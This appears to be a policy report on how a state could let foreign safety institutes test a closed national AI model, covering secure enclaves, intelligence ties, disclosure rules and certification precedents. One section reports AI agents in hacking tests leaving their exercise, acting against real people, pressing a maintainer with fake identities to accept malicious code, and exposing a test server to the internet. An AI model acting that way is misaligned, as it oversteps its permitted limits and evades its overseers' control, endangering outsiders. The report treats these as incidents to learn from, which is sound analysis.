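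1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave with software that both have agreed on. Its only special power is to switch the machine off.
2. Both parties ask the chip for its signed report and compare the hashes with the software they expect.
3. The model's owner sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. Each party reviews the code that will run. An owner can black out secret parts if the enclave ensures that they call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
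5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The evaluator can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the owner the questions. The report can also link the hash to the run that produced the score, which a hash alone cannot do.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of joint computation, tried it in 2024 with the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which tested the procedure with no real secrets at stake. GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took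 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove afterwards which model earned a score. The enclave signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, test code and questions, and publishes it in a public log. A user who later talks to the model through another enclave can check that it is the version the auditor tested. The paper reports a trial with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on three public benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor and a GPU.

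| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General knowledge questions correct, % | 51.4 | 52.6 | 58.9 |
| Toxic responses, % | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which probably caused much of the drop in accuracy. At 1.84 tokens per second, one such machine would take about 17 years to generate a billion tokens.

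Enclaves on GPUs should add far less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times, while Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate of less than 5 percent. Neither team measured it. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that several sealed GPUs could not work together. A model the size of K-EXAONE 2.0 would need at least ten of the GPUs used in the later pilots, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Trask and colleagues name clusters of sealed GPUs as their next step.

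### Google's test with Singapore

On 27 August 2026 Google announced a double-blind evaluation of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

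OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the answers. The Singapore test is the closest recorded example of what a host state would need, because a government institute tested a foreign company's closed model under these conditions.

The stakes were low, however, because Google already sold Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to the public and the model is small by Google's standards. Trask and colleagues publish no scores from either test, so outsiders cannot compare the results with an ordinary evaluation.

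The seal also depended on Google more than the design intends. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire, but Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. During the project, Google's engineers could not rewrite the model's software using only open components, so some code remained closed to inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Trask and colleagues disclose these limitations and plan to work on them.

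A host state would face a similar problem in reverse, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips in these pilots, are American companies. A government that built a model to avoid depending on foreign firms would have to trust them to keep its weights secret. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers' chips, so that each party can choose whose signature to believe. This makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely, because one flawed chip is enough to reveal the weights. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware.

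An enclave can also hide the evaluator's own mistakes. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the test code releases a single overall result. Had Japan tested GLM-5.3 that way, it would have received the misleading first score with a valid signature and no log to explain it. AVERI could read the model's answers in the Google pilot, and a visiting evaluator should insist on the same. Both sides would also have to approve the test code again after every correction, which would have slowed the Japanese repair considerably. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs.

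Governments and funders are interested all the same. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing models while the data, model or benchmark stays confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. The British, American and Singaporean institutes have all worked with OpenMined or agreed to do so, which could make it easier for them to offer a host state a common procedure.

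### An evaluator's own security

The UK institute, the most experienced of the likely visiting evaluators, had a serious security incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models made 122 attempts in all at simulated hacking exercises. The institute had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

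In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The agents did not break out of their test environment or attack the institute's own systems, and nobody stole any weights. The slow detection is the worrying part for a host state. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but the security team noticed odd traffic only on the morning of 28 July, then stopped all the runs within an hour. In three days, an intruder could copy a 750-gigabyte model at about 3 megabytes per second, which an ordinary office connection can carry. The institute might well have noticed such a large transfer sooner, but its general monitoring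 was not designed to watch the tests as they ran.

The institute blamed several of its own decisions. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. In other runs, agents had the right instructions and misbehaved anyway.

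Testing at home would not necessarily have been safer. On 27 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet from an isolated test environment and accessed some of Hugging Face's internal data, according to Paubox (2026). In its account of the British incident, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet, but that the set-up had not worked. OpenAI has promised to review how it approves internet access for outside testers and when a test must stop.

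After the incident, UK AISI promised to justify internet access case by case and to build finer network controls into its hacking exercises. It also said it would monitor tests as they run, with the ability to block an agent, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It planned an outside review by METR. It published an update on its security changes and the work still to do on 1 October, and a study of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October.

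A host state could require these remedies, such as live monitoring and no open internet access, before letting an institute query its model. It could also keep the agents on its own network, where it could cut the connection itself. The host would then be responsible if an agent escaped, and would need staff who could recognise the signs of an escape.

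## Intelligence and prestige objections

Traffic limits and sealed processors can keep a visiting evaluator from taking a model's weights, but not from learning the model's weaknesses, which is the purpose of the visit. The evaluator works for a government that also spies, so its findings could reach an intelligence agency. A host that built a model partly to show off its country's abilities may also resent a foreign official calling the model second-rate or unsafe.

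### Safety institutes and intelligence agencies

Suppose a ministry uses the national model to summarise letters from the public, and a visiting evaluator discovers that a certain sentence hidden in a letter makes the model paste other people's files into its reply. The ministry would want to know so that it could fix the flaw. A foreign intelligence agency that learned of the flaw could send such a letter, and would have good reason to keep the flaw secret. An evaluator who asks how the government uses the model, as a careful one should, also learns which state systems depend on it.

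The worry that safety institutes might pass findings to intelligence agencies comes from the institutes' close and publicly acknowledged links with the security services. No such case appears to have been documented.

In the United States, working with intelligence agencies is part of the safety institute's job. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the institute, now called CAISI, to develop and run evaluations with the Pentagon and the Intelligence Community, among others. CAISI also chairs TRAINS, a taskforce on AI's national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists ten national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, among the founding members. The institute announced the taskforce in November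 2024, as the United States prepared to host the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

In May 2026 CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over models with reduced safeguards or none, evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

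A month later, President Trump's executive order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of hacking tests, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He was talking about the commercial market, and access could mean anything from an ordinary subscription to security testing. But Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) also cites New York Times reporting that the agency, in addition to its role in classifying models, was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

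The encryption affair of December 2026 is closer to what a host would fear. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. The companies informed the NSA themselves, so the episode doesn't show CAISI passing anything on. Still, a foreign government whose model had made similar progress would probably assume that telling CAISI meant telling the NSA.

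Britain's institute has comparable ties. In 2023 the UK government put Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a deputy national security adviser on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. UK AISI named both in a review of its first year. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they told the UK Parliament that it would work with the national security community and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The Ministry of Defence's science laboratory helps it assess AI abilities with both civilian and military uses, according to DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*.

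Britain also belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, that the institute's partnership with Washington was "very robust". CEPA attributes this to the Five Eyes. Four of the five countries are among the Network's ten members, so a host that invites one of them has to consider whether the findings could reach the other three.

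Safety institutes' ties to defence and intelligence agencies have innocent reasons. Someone has to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work, and most people who can do that work for defence laboratories. The ties are evidence that a channel to these agencies exists, but they don't establish that anyone has misused it.

### Limits a host could set

A host could demand written limits. The American order lists protections developers can expect when they share a model, including confidentiality, safeguards against dishonest insiders, and restrictions on use and disclosure. Restrictions on use matter most here. The host would want the evaluator to promise to share its findings only with named people and only for safety purposes, but the host could not check whether the evaluator's government kept that promise.

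An institute has a selfish reason to keep its word, because one proven leak would probably end its invitations to test models abroad. But it can't bind its own government. Britain's institute is a directorate of a ministry, and officials in Washington have already overruled CAISI, the American institute, on what it may publish.

The host could also let the evaluator test only the model, without access to its ministries. This would hide which state systems depend on the model, but the evaluator might miss the flaw in the letter example, which appears only when the model has access to other people's files.

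Finally, the host could ask to be told about each flaw immediately and fix it before the evaluator sends its report home. An intelligence agency would then have little use for the information. This works well for a faulty filter, but less well for a general tendency to obey hidden instructions, which is harder to train away.

### Secrets in the test questions

Testing can also expose the visiting evaluator's secrets. A marking guide for testing whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon might contain classified facts. The questions can reveal information even without the answers. If an evaluator asks 30 questions about one step in making a pathogen and none about the others, the host's engineers can guess which step the evaluator's government considers hardest.

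CEPA notes that safety institutes have national security information that AI companies lack, and treats this as one of their main advantages. But when a foreign government owns the model, the evaluator has reason to avoid using that information in its tests, because the host can read every question, whether testing takes place on its premises or through a remote interface.

The host therefore wants the model to stay on its own machines, while an evaluator with classified questions wants it in a secure facility in the evaluator's own country, which means obtaining the weights. A sealed processor could in principle satisfy both, but no public trial of one has used real weapons secrets.

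A visiting evaluator could test the model without bringing classified questions. CAISI's 2025 mandate covers unclassified evaluations, which might be enough to identify a weak model. If a strong model answered an unclassified question well, the evaluator would have to judge whether the model also knew the classified part.

Results can be secret as well. Under the American order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complaining about the NSA's power to designate models: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that in August the White House announced that its framework for testing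 models was ready but declined to disclose its contents. An American company may tolerate this secrecy from its own government, but a host state that opened its model to foreigners and never saw the results would gain nothing.

### Thurnherr's framework for sharing information

Governments have to decide which of these secrets to share and with whom. Thurnherr's advice to the British and American institutes starts with the benefits. Sharing may build agreement about risks, which spares companies a tangle of conflicting demands. It may build trust, and it may help other institutes to become competent sooner. If a piece of information offers one of these benefits, two questions follow:

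1. Could it contain proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable models or increase national security risks?

If both answers are no, the institutes should share it with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still share it with a particular ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

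| Thurnherr's group | What it contains | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default ("No Brainers") | Lessons about running an institute; standards for testing and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Little to steal, and other institutes improve faster |
| Case by case ("Gray Area") | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; results that the institutes share after a model's release | Helpful to partners, but methods could help criminals, and companies may object to results |
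| Trusted allies only, if anyone ("High Trust") | Pre-release access; results before release; weights, training data and trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | A leak could help commercial competitors or rival states |

A test result belongs in the most restricted group before the model is released and in a less restricted one afterwards. Before release, it could reveal to a competitor what is coming and which lines of research have succeeded. After release, anyone can examine the product, and the main remaining drawback of sharing the result is annoying the developer. Pre-release access to the model belongs in the most restricted group for the same reasons, and also because the recipient could run its own tests, so the owner could not know in advance what it was giving away.

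Thurnherr accepts that the framework is provisional and that its categories are broad. Results on biology, for example, may be much more sensitive than results on translation. The framework also depends on institutes needing companies' goodwill, which would matter less if institutes could compel developers to cooperate.

### How the framework fits 2026

The events of 2026 fit the first group well. The Network's members agreed on testing guidance, and several use Britain's Inspect software.

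Allies made opposite choices about publishing test results after a model's release. The UK institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week of the model's limited release, according to CEPA. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while it continued testing internally. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so either the pause was short or it did not cover foreign models. Thurnherr's advice to decide case by case, according to domestic priorities, fits these choices but doesn't help predict them.

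The framework does worst on pre-release access. Until the summer, Britain looked like the trusted ally that Thurnherr had in mind. CEPA describes the UK institute as the only body outside the United States with access to judge the safety of Mythos, but Britain then lost early access to some models. Thurnherr describes institutes deciding what to do with information they hold, but in 2026 the companies held the models, and the White House and the Commerce Department intervened. CAISI had no public part in the decision. The June controls were so blunt that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

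Thurnherr's framework also doesn't cover a request to wait. It separates results before release from results after it, but Washington wanted something in between, with its own testers going first and the British a little later. Thurnherr worries about leaks, while the reason given by officials for the September request was to secure American systems first. The encryption affair fits Thurnherr's concern better, since intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

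Under Thurnherr's framework, a yes to either of these two questions rules out opening a model to the Network as a whole. A host state's own closed model is proprietary, so the answer to the first question is yes. A government following the framework might still open the model to one trusted ally, which is often a country whose intelligence agencies already work closely with its own.

### National pride and public scores

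South Korea's government has openly aimed to make the country one of the world's top three in AI. At a January 2026 briefing, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung promised that the ministry would help the national models become "a source of pride". Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reproduces the briefing, at which Ryu named LG the overall winner but would not give the other teams' scores or ranks, to avoid harming the companies.

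Ryu also said that some of the models, including LG's, had matched or beaten their targets. But each company had chosen the foreign model it was measured against. A visiting evaluator would choose its own comparisons, probably the strongest models available, and could find that a Korean model that scored over 100 percent of its target was many months behind the frontier.

A low score is embarrassing, but an evaluator with access to the weights or training records might also find that part of a "national" model came from abroad, which would undermine the reason for building it. The quarrel over Naver's borrowed encoders points to this risk, though Naver had disclosed the borrowing in its own technical report. The ministry also heard complaints about how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited earlier work, and treated them as a matter of research ethics that did not affect who passed.

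South Korea is only one country, and its officials have been more secretive at some times than at others. By August, the press could report how all four remaining teams had scored on a foreign benchmarking company's index. But the ministry had chosen that company and decided how much its scores would count, and it would not have that control over a foreign government's announcement.

Testing governments have given hosts good reason to worry about how results will be announced. The Commerce Secretary used CAISI's results to advertise American AI, and CAISI's mandate includes assessing "the state of international AI competition". When Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, he praised it for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Cairncross told a conference in August that he wanted to make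 American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth" (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). He had helped to stop CAISI's reports, and his office later asked companies to hold models back from Britain. A host could reasonably doubt that the US government would treat a competing national model as a purely technical matter.

The British AI Security Institute is more restrained, but it also ranks models. Its home page features the institute's estimate of how many months two Chinese models are behind closed ones.

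### Rules for publishing the results

A host could insist on a confidential report. Some peer reviews of nuclear power plants are already confidential, and CAISI apparently kept testing after officials told it to stop publishing, so an institute can function without publicity. But the host must receive the full report, including the transcripts, which the American order does not guarantee to developers. Secrecy would also keep the findings from others who could use them. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe products, and citizens of the host country would have a similar interest in findings about their own government's model.

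The host could also ask to comment before the evaluator finishes its report. This could improve the test as well as protect the host's pride. If Z.ai's engineers had seen Japan's first score for GLM-5.3, they could have pointed out at once that the model was not submitting its attacks. Anthropic was able to edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, but a host government with that power would be tempted to remove the worst finding. It would be fairer to publish the host's reply next to the evaluator's unchanged conclusions.

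An evaluator could also report only whether the model had crossed an agreed danger line, such as completing an attack on a small company network without help, and not publish a score or compare the model with foreign ones. But many dangerous abilities are also signs of competence. A finding that the model can't help an attacker much would reassure neighbouring countries and also suggest to voters that their expensive model is weak. A finding of danger might even flatter the developers. The most embarrassing finding would be weak safeguards, because a model that isn't especially capable but still answers criminals' questions suggests carelessness.

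Reciprocity would make the arrangement look less like an inspection. If two countries tested each other's models, each would know something embarrassing about the other and have a reason to be discreet. Both would need a closed model and a competent institute, which excludes most countries. A country with a sovereign model also could not count on reciprocal access to the best American models, after what happened to Britain.

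A workable agreement would probably combine several of these terms. The host would see everything and have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors and fix flaws. The public would learn that a test had taken place, which version of the model the evaluator tested and how, and whether the model crossed the agreed line. Both sides would also need to agree in advance on an exception for serious dangers to other countries, because an evaluator that had promised complete silence could not warn them. Bradley can imagine institutes sharing warnings about catastrophic risks even with China, for example about a model that could help build a biological weapon.

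The agreement should also come from someone with the authority to keep it. A promise from CAISI's director would offer little protection if the White House could overrule it, so the host would do better to have the evaluator's government sign.

### An ally, a rival or a neutral country

No government is publicly known to have faced this choice, so the following comparison is an inference from the evidence so far. Suppose South Korea keeps its planned security model closed, trains it partly on weaknesses in its own systems, and wants a foreign institute to test the model.

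| Possible evaluator | Intelligence objection | Prestige objection | Other difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (close ally) | Serious, though the two countries already cooperate on defence | Strongest | The evaluator's government promotes competing models |
| China (rival) | Decisive | Weak | Washington would probably object |
| Singapore (neutral third country) | Weaker | Weakest | It may lack classified knowledge about weapons |

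An American test would be the most informative, because CAISI can call on the NSA and the national laboratories. Seoul and Washington also share an adversary in North Korea, so Seoul might accept that American intelligence agencies would learn something from the test. It would still want to keep the list of its own weaknesses out of it. The greater difficulty is political, because American officials want the world to use American models. But a good verdict from a competitor would be worth more to Korea than praise from its own ministry.

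Prestige would hardly matter if China's own safety institute did the testing, because South Koreans would discount a harsh verdict as propaganda. But no South Korean government could give North Korea's main ally a model trained on South Korean vulnerabilities, whatever the agreement said. Cooperation would have to be limited to warnings about dangers that threatened both countries.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could act as an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. That makes it less of a commercial competitor than CAISI, but Britain's membership in the Five Eyes means it is not neutral on intelligence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also argue that Britain will need domestic firms to evaluate AI in some critical national infrastructure. A host state could use the same argument to refuse British testing of its own systems.

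Singapore is outside the Five Eyes, and its institute has already run joint tests with Korea's, so the two know each other's methods. Because Singapore's institute also works closely with the British and American institutes, Korea would need a promise that it would not share the results. Singapore's institute could test hacking ability and data leaks. For questions about nuclear or biological weapons, Korea might have to rely on its own institute and defence scientists, which would leave the most dangerous abilities without an outside check.

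## Mutual recognition and peer review in other fields

South Korea might never let a foreign institute test its planned security model but still want other governments to trust it. Governments have dealt with similar problems in other fields for decades. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results or certificates as its own, so a foreign tester may never see the product. Under peer review, experts from other members of a group examine one member's practices and report on them. Governments use mutual recognition for the security of IT products and the safety of chemicals, while nuclear operators and financial regulators use peer review.

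### Certificates for secure IT products

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, databases and smart cards. A government that buys a firewall can't practically inspect its insides, so it relies on a certificate. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, who worked as an evaluator from 2019 to 2021, describes how a vendor gets one:

1. The vendor writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security claims and draws a boundary around the parts that the evaluators will examine.
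2. The vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. The laboratory sets up the product by following the vendor's own instructions, runs the tests and looks for known weaknesses.
3. The laboratory sends a detailed technical report to the national certification body.
4. The certification body reviews the work and issues the certificate. It publishes the security target and a summary report, but the laboratory's technical report stays private.

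The process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few vendors would repeat it in every country, so governments signed the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement in May 2000. Every member accepts the certificates that other members issue. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 members that issue certificates and 13 "consuming" members that only accept them. Five more consuming members had joined by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, making 36 members in total. Consuming members such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Bangladesh can use the certificates without running a certification body.

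Many of the bodies involved belong to intelligence services or work closely with them. The original agreement, Common Criteria (2000), names the signals intelligence agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Canada among its participants. The American body belongs to the Department of Defense and has its office at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. Spain's is part of the national intelligence centre. Other governments still accept certificates from these bodies. They can do so because the secrets usually belong to a vendor, which chooses the country where it will reveal them.

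### How a country becomes an issuer

A country that wants to issue certificates must show that its certification body works to the common standard. Under the arrangement's rules, experts from existing issuers study the candidate's procedures and then watch it oversee the evaluation of a real product, an exercise called shadow certification. Existing issuers also check one another periodically. Poland joined as a consumer in December 2018 and became an issuer in February 2023.

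Shadow certification would suit a nervous host state better than a visit from foreign testers. Singapore's institute, for example, could watch Korea's institute test a closed Korean model and judge whether it tested the model properly. Singapore's staff would still see some of the questions and answers, but they would not need to query the model or hold its weights.

Some countries have instead stopped issuing certificates. New Zealand did so in 2021 to match the effort it was putting in. Britain stopped in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that few British vendors wanted certificates and that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to cybersecurity as a whole. Even a country with plenty of expertise may decide that running a certification body is not worth the trouble.

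### Limits on recognition

The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, and a higher level means a deeper examination. Members recognise certificates up to level 4 only if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that an international group has written for one type of product. Otherwise they recognise certificates only up to level 2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. If Germany examines a product at level 5 without such a profile, Canada need only treat it as a level 2 product. Governments therefore accept each other's basic checks but not necessarily the deeper ones, even though those are where they would most like to save money.

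A smaller group of European countries has a separate agreement to recognise deeper evaluations of smart cards, but at first only from the German, French, British and Dutch bodies, according to BSI, the German one. The United States also has its own list of approved products. To get on that list, a vendor with a Swedish certificate has to pass an extra check that its security target exactly matches the American requirements, according to *Scheme Note 21 NIAP PP Certifications* from CSEC, Sweden's certification body.

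The arrangement also has a national security exception. A member can decline to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with its laws, particularly if the product would protect classified information. A certificate also does not oblige anyone to buy the product. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* states that certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

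These limits let the scheme work despite serious political mistrust. In June 2021 Spain's certification body certified a firewall from Positive Technologies, a Russian company that the US Treasury had sanctioned two months earlier for supporting Russian intelligence. Spanish and Dutch certificates also cover several Huawei databases, although American federal agencies may not buy Huawei's telecommunications equipment. The United States did not need to leave the arrangement over these certificates, because it could ignore them when it mattered.

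Governments make some certified products themselves, and at least some of these are tested in their own country. On the June 2024 list, Spain's certification body certified an electronic passport from the Spanish state mint, India's certified a router from a government research centre, and Turkey's certified software from Havelsan, a defence company that belongs to an armed forces foundation. Similarly, Korea's institute could test a Korean sovereign AI model while other governments relied on the result. That would remove most of the host's concerns about visiting foreign testers, but the Korean state would be evaluating its own model.

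### Did certification make products safer?

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used software to match the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates to a public database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the 1,631 active certificates and 274 of the 3,725 archived ones. These are probably undercounts, because the software looked for close matches between product names. About 89 percent of the matches it found were correct. The researchers left smart cards out of the further analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

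The study then used rank correlation to test whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder vulnerabilities. Rank correlation runs from −1 (as one quantity rises, the other always falls) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to 1. Assurance level had practically no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02) and a moderate negative correlation with their average severity (−0.28). Deeper evaluation may therefore help prevent the worst flaws, although products submitted for high levels probably differ in other ways too. The study compares certified products only with one another, so it can't show whether certification is better than no certification.

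About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certificate date, so the evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41 percent were already public, which is harder to excuse. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand.

Patel explains why such gaps persist. The vendor pays the laboratory and can choose a different one next time, and nothing obliges a laboratory to find an unknown flaw. The certificate also covers only one version in one configuration. When the vendor issues a security patch, a customer can install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Patel acknowledges that the account rests partly on one person's experience in one laboratory and does not measure how common each failure is.

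A country that relies on foreign certificates also needs to be told about new flaws, and Estonia learned of one late. In 2017 researchers found that certain chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak cryptographic keys, a flaw known as ROCA. An Austrian provider's incident memo reached all EU members on 20 June, but it did not alert the Estonian government because it named two products that Estonia's identity cards did not use. The cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library. The government found out at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with their cards.

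References between published certificates would not have warned Estonia either. Janovsky and colleagues followed them from the two products in the memo and reached the vulnerable chip's certificates and more than a hundred others that cited them, but not the certificate Estonia's cards relied on. A government that relies on foreign certificates therefore needs the vendor or the certifying country to tell it which products a flaw affects.

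### Chemical safety data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a stronger system for chemicals. Its OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) is legally binding on members. It covers safety studies of industrial chemicals, pesticides, medicines, cosmetics and similar products, though not trials on people. OECD gives three conditions under which a member must accept a study from another country:

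1. The laboratory followed the OECD's common test methods and its principles of good laboratory practice, which govern how a laboratory plans, records and reports its work.
2. The country's own monitoring programme had inspected the laboratory.
3. The OECD had successfully evaluated that monitoring programme.

National inspectors check laboratories, and foreign experts check the inspectors. A regulator in Tokyo doesn't send anyone to a French laboratory, but it can rely on foreign experts' evaluation of the French inspectors. Switzerland's programme, for example, had its latest on-site evaluation in November 2024, according to the Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals.

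The duty to accept a study means the receiving country must use it in its assessment, but that country still interprets the results itself and decides what data it requires. Two regulators can accept the same rat study and reach opposite decisions about the pesticide. A similar rule would suit AI. A government could promise to read another institute's test of a model, provided the test followed an agreed method, without promising to agree that the model was safe.

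The monitoring requirement applies to OECD members as well. An undated OECD list, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, shows no successful evaluation for at least seven of them: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg. These members must accept other countries' data, but other countries need not accept theirs.

### How outsiders joined the chemicals system

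Countries outside the OECD can join in stages, which OECD describes:

1. The government declares provisional adherence. From then on it must accept qualifying studies from full participants, but they need not accept its own.
2. It builds a monitoring programme. Its officials attend the OECD working group and training courses, and observe evaluations in other countries.
3. Three experts visit and evaluate the programme, then report to the working group.
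4. If the working group is satisfied, the OECD Council can invite the country to become a full adherent, whose studies the others must accept.

Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have completed the process of joining the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system. *Development of Compliance Monitoring Authority to OECD GLP Mutual Acceptance of Data* (Sooksomboon, 2025) reports that Thailand was evaluated in 2018 and that the OECD Council approved its full adherence on 7 September 2020. Argentina's adherence covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so a country can start with the fields in which it is competent.

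The newcomer accepts everybody else's data first and benefits only once it has proved itself, which gives it a strong reason to finish the process. The training and observer visits also help it become competent, which the Common Criteria's consumer role does not in itself do.

Laboratories in countries without a recognised programme sometimes seek inspection or certification abroad. Medicilon, a Shanghai contract laboratory, reports that it holds a good laboratory practice certificate from Mexico and has passed a Hungarian inspection. But according to the British guidance *Selection and use of GLP test sites located outside the UK*, participating countries need not accept data from a laboratory that its own national authority does not periodically inspect. Foreign inspection can therefore help a laboratory's reputation, but it does not give the laboratory a legal right to have its data accepted.

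The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than 309 million euros a year, mainly by avoiding repeated tests. The system also reduces the number of animals used in testing. The estimate does not cover whether fewer people were harmed. The acceptance rules were binding from the start, as MHRA's *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019) stresses, and no comparable group of countries operated without them.

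The OECD has more than 160 test methods and has amended the collection almost every year. In June 2025 it announced 56 updates (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025, *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*). But most updates refine a test or add one, and a skin irritation test does not stop working when chemists invent more sophisticated substances.

### Nuclear peer reviews

Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. Nearly every company that runs a commercial power reactor belongs to it. For a peer review, a team of experienced staff from other operators spends two or three weeks at a plant, compares the work it observes with shared performance standards and tells the managers what to improve. Since the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO has aimed to review each station about every four years. The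 report goes to the operator and stays confidential so that staff can discuss mistakes without making them public.

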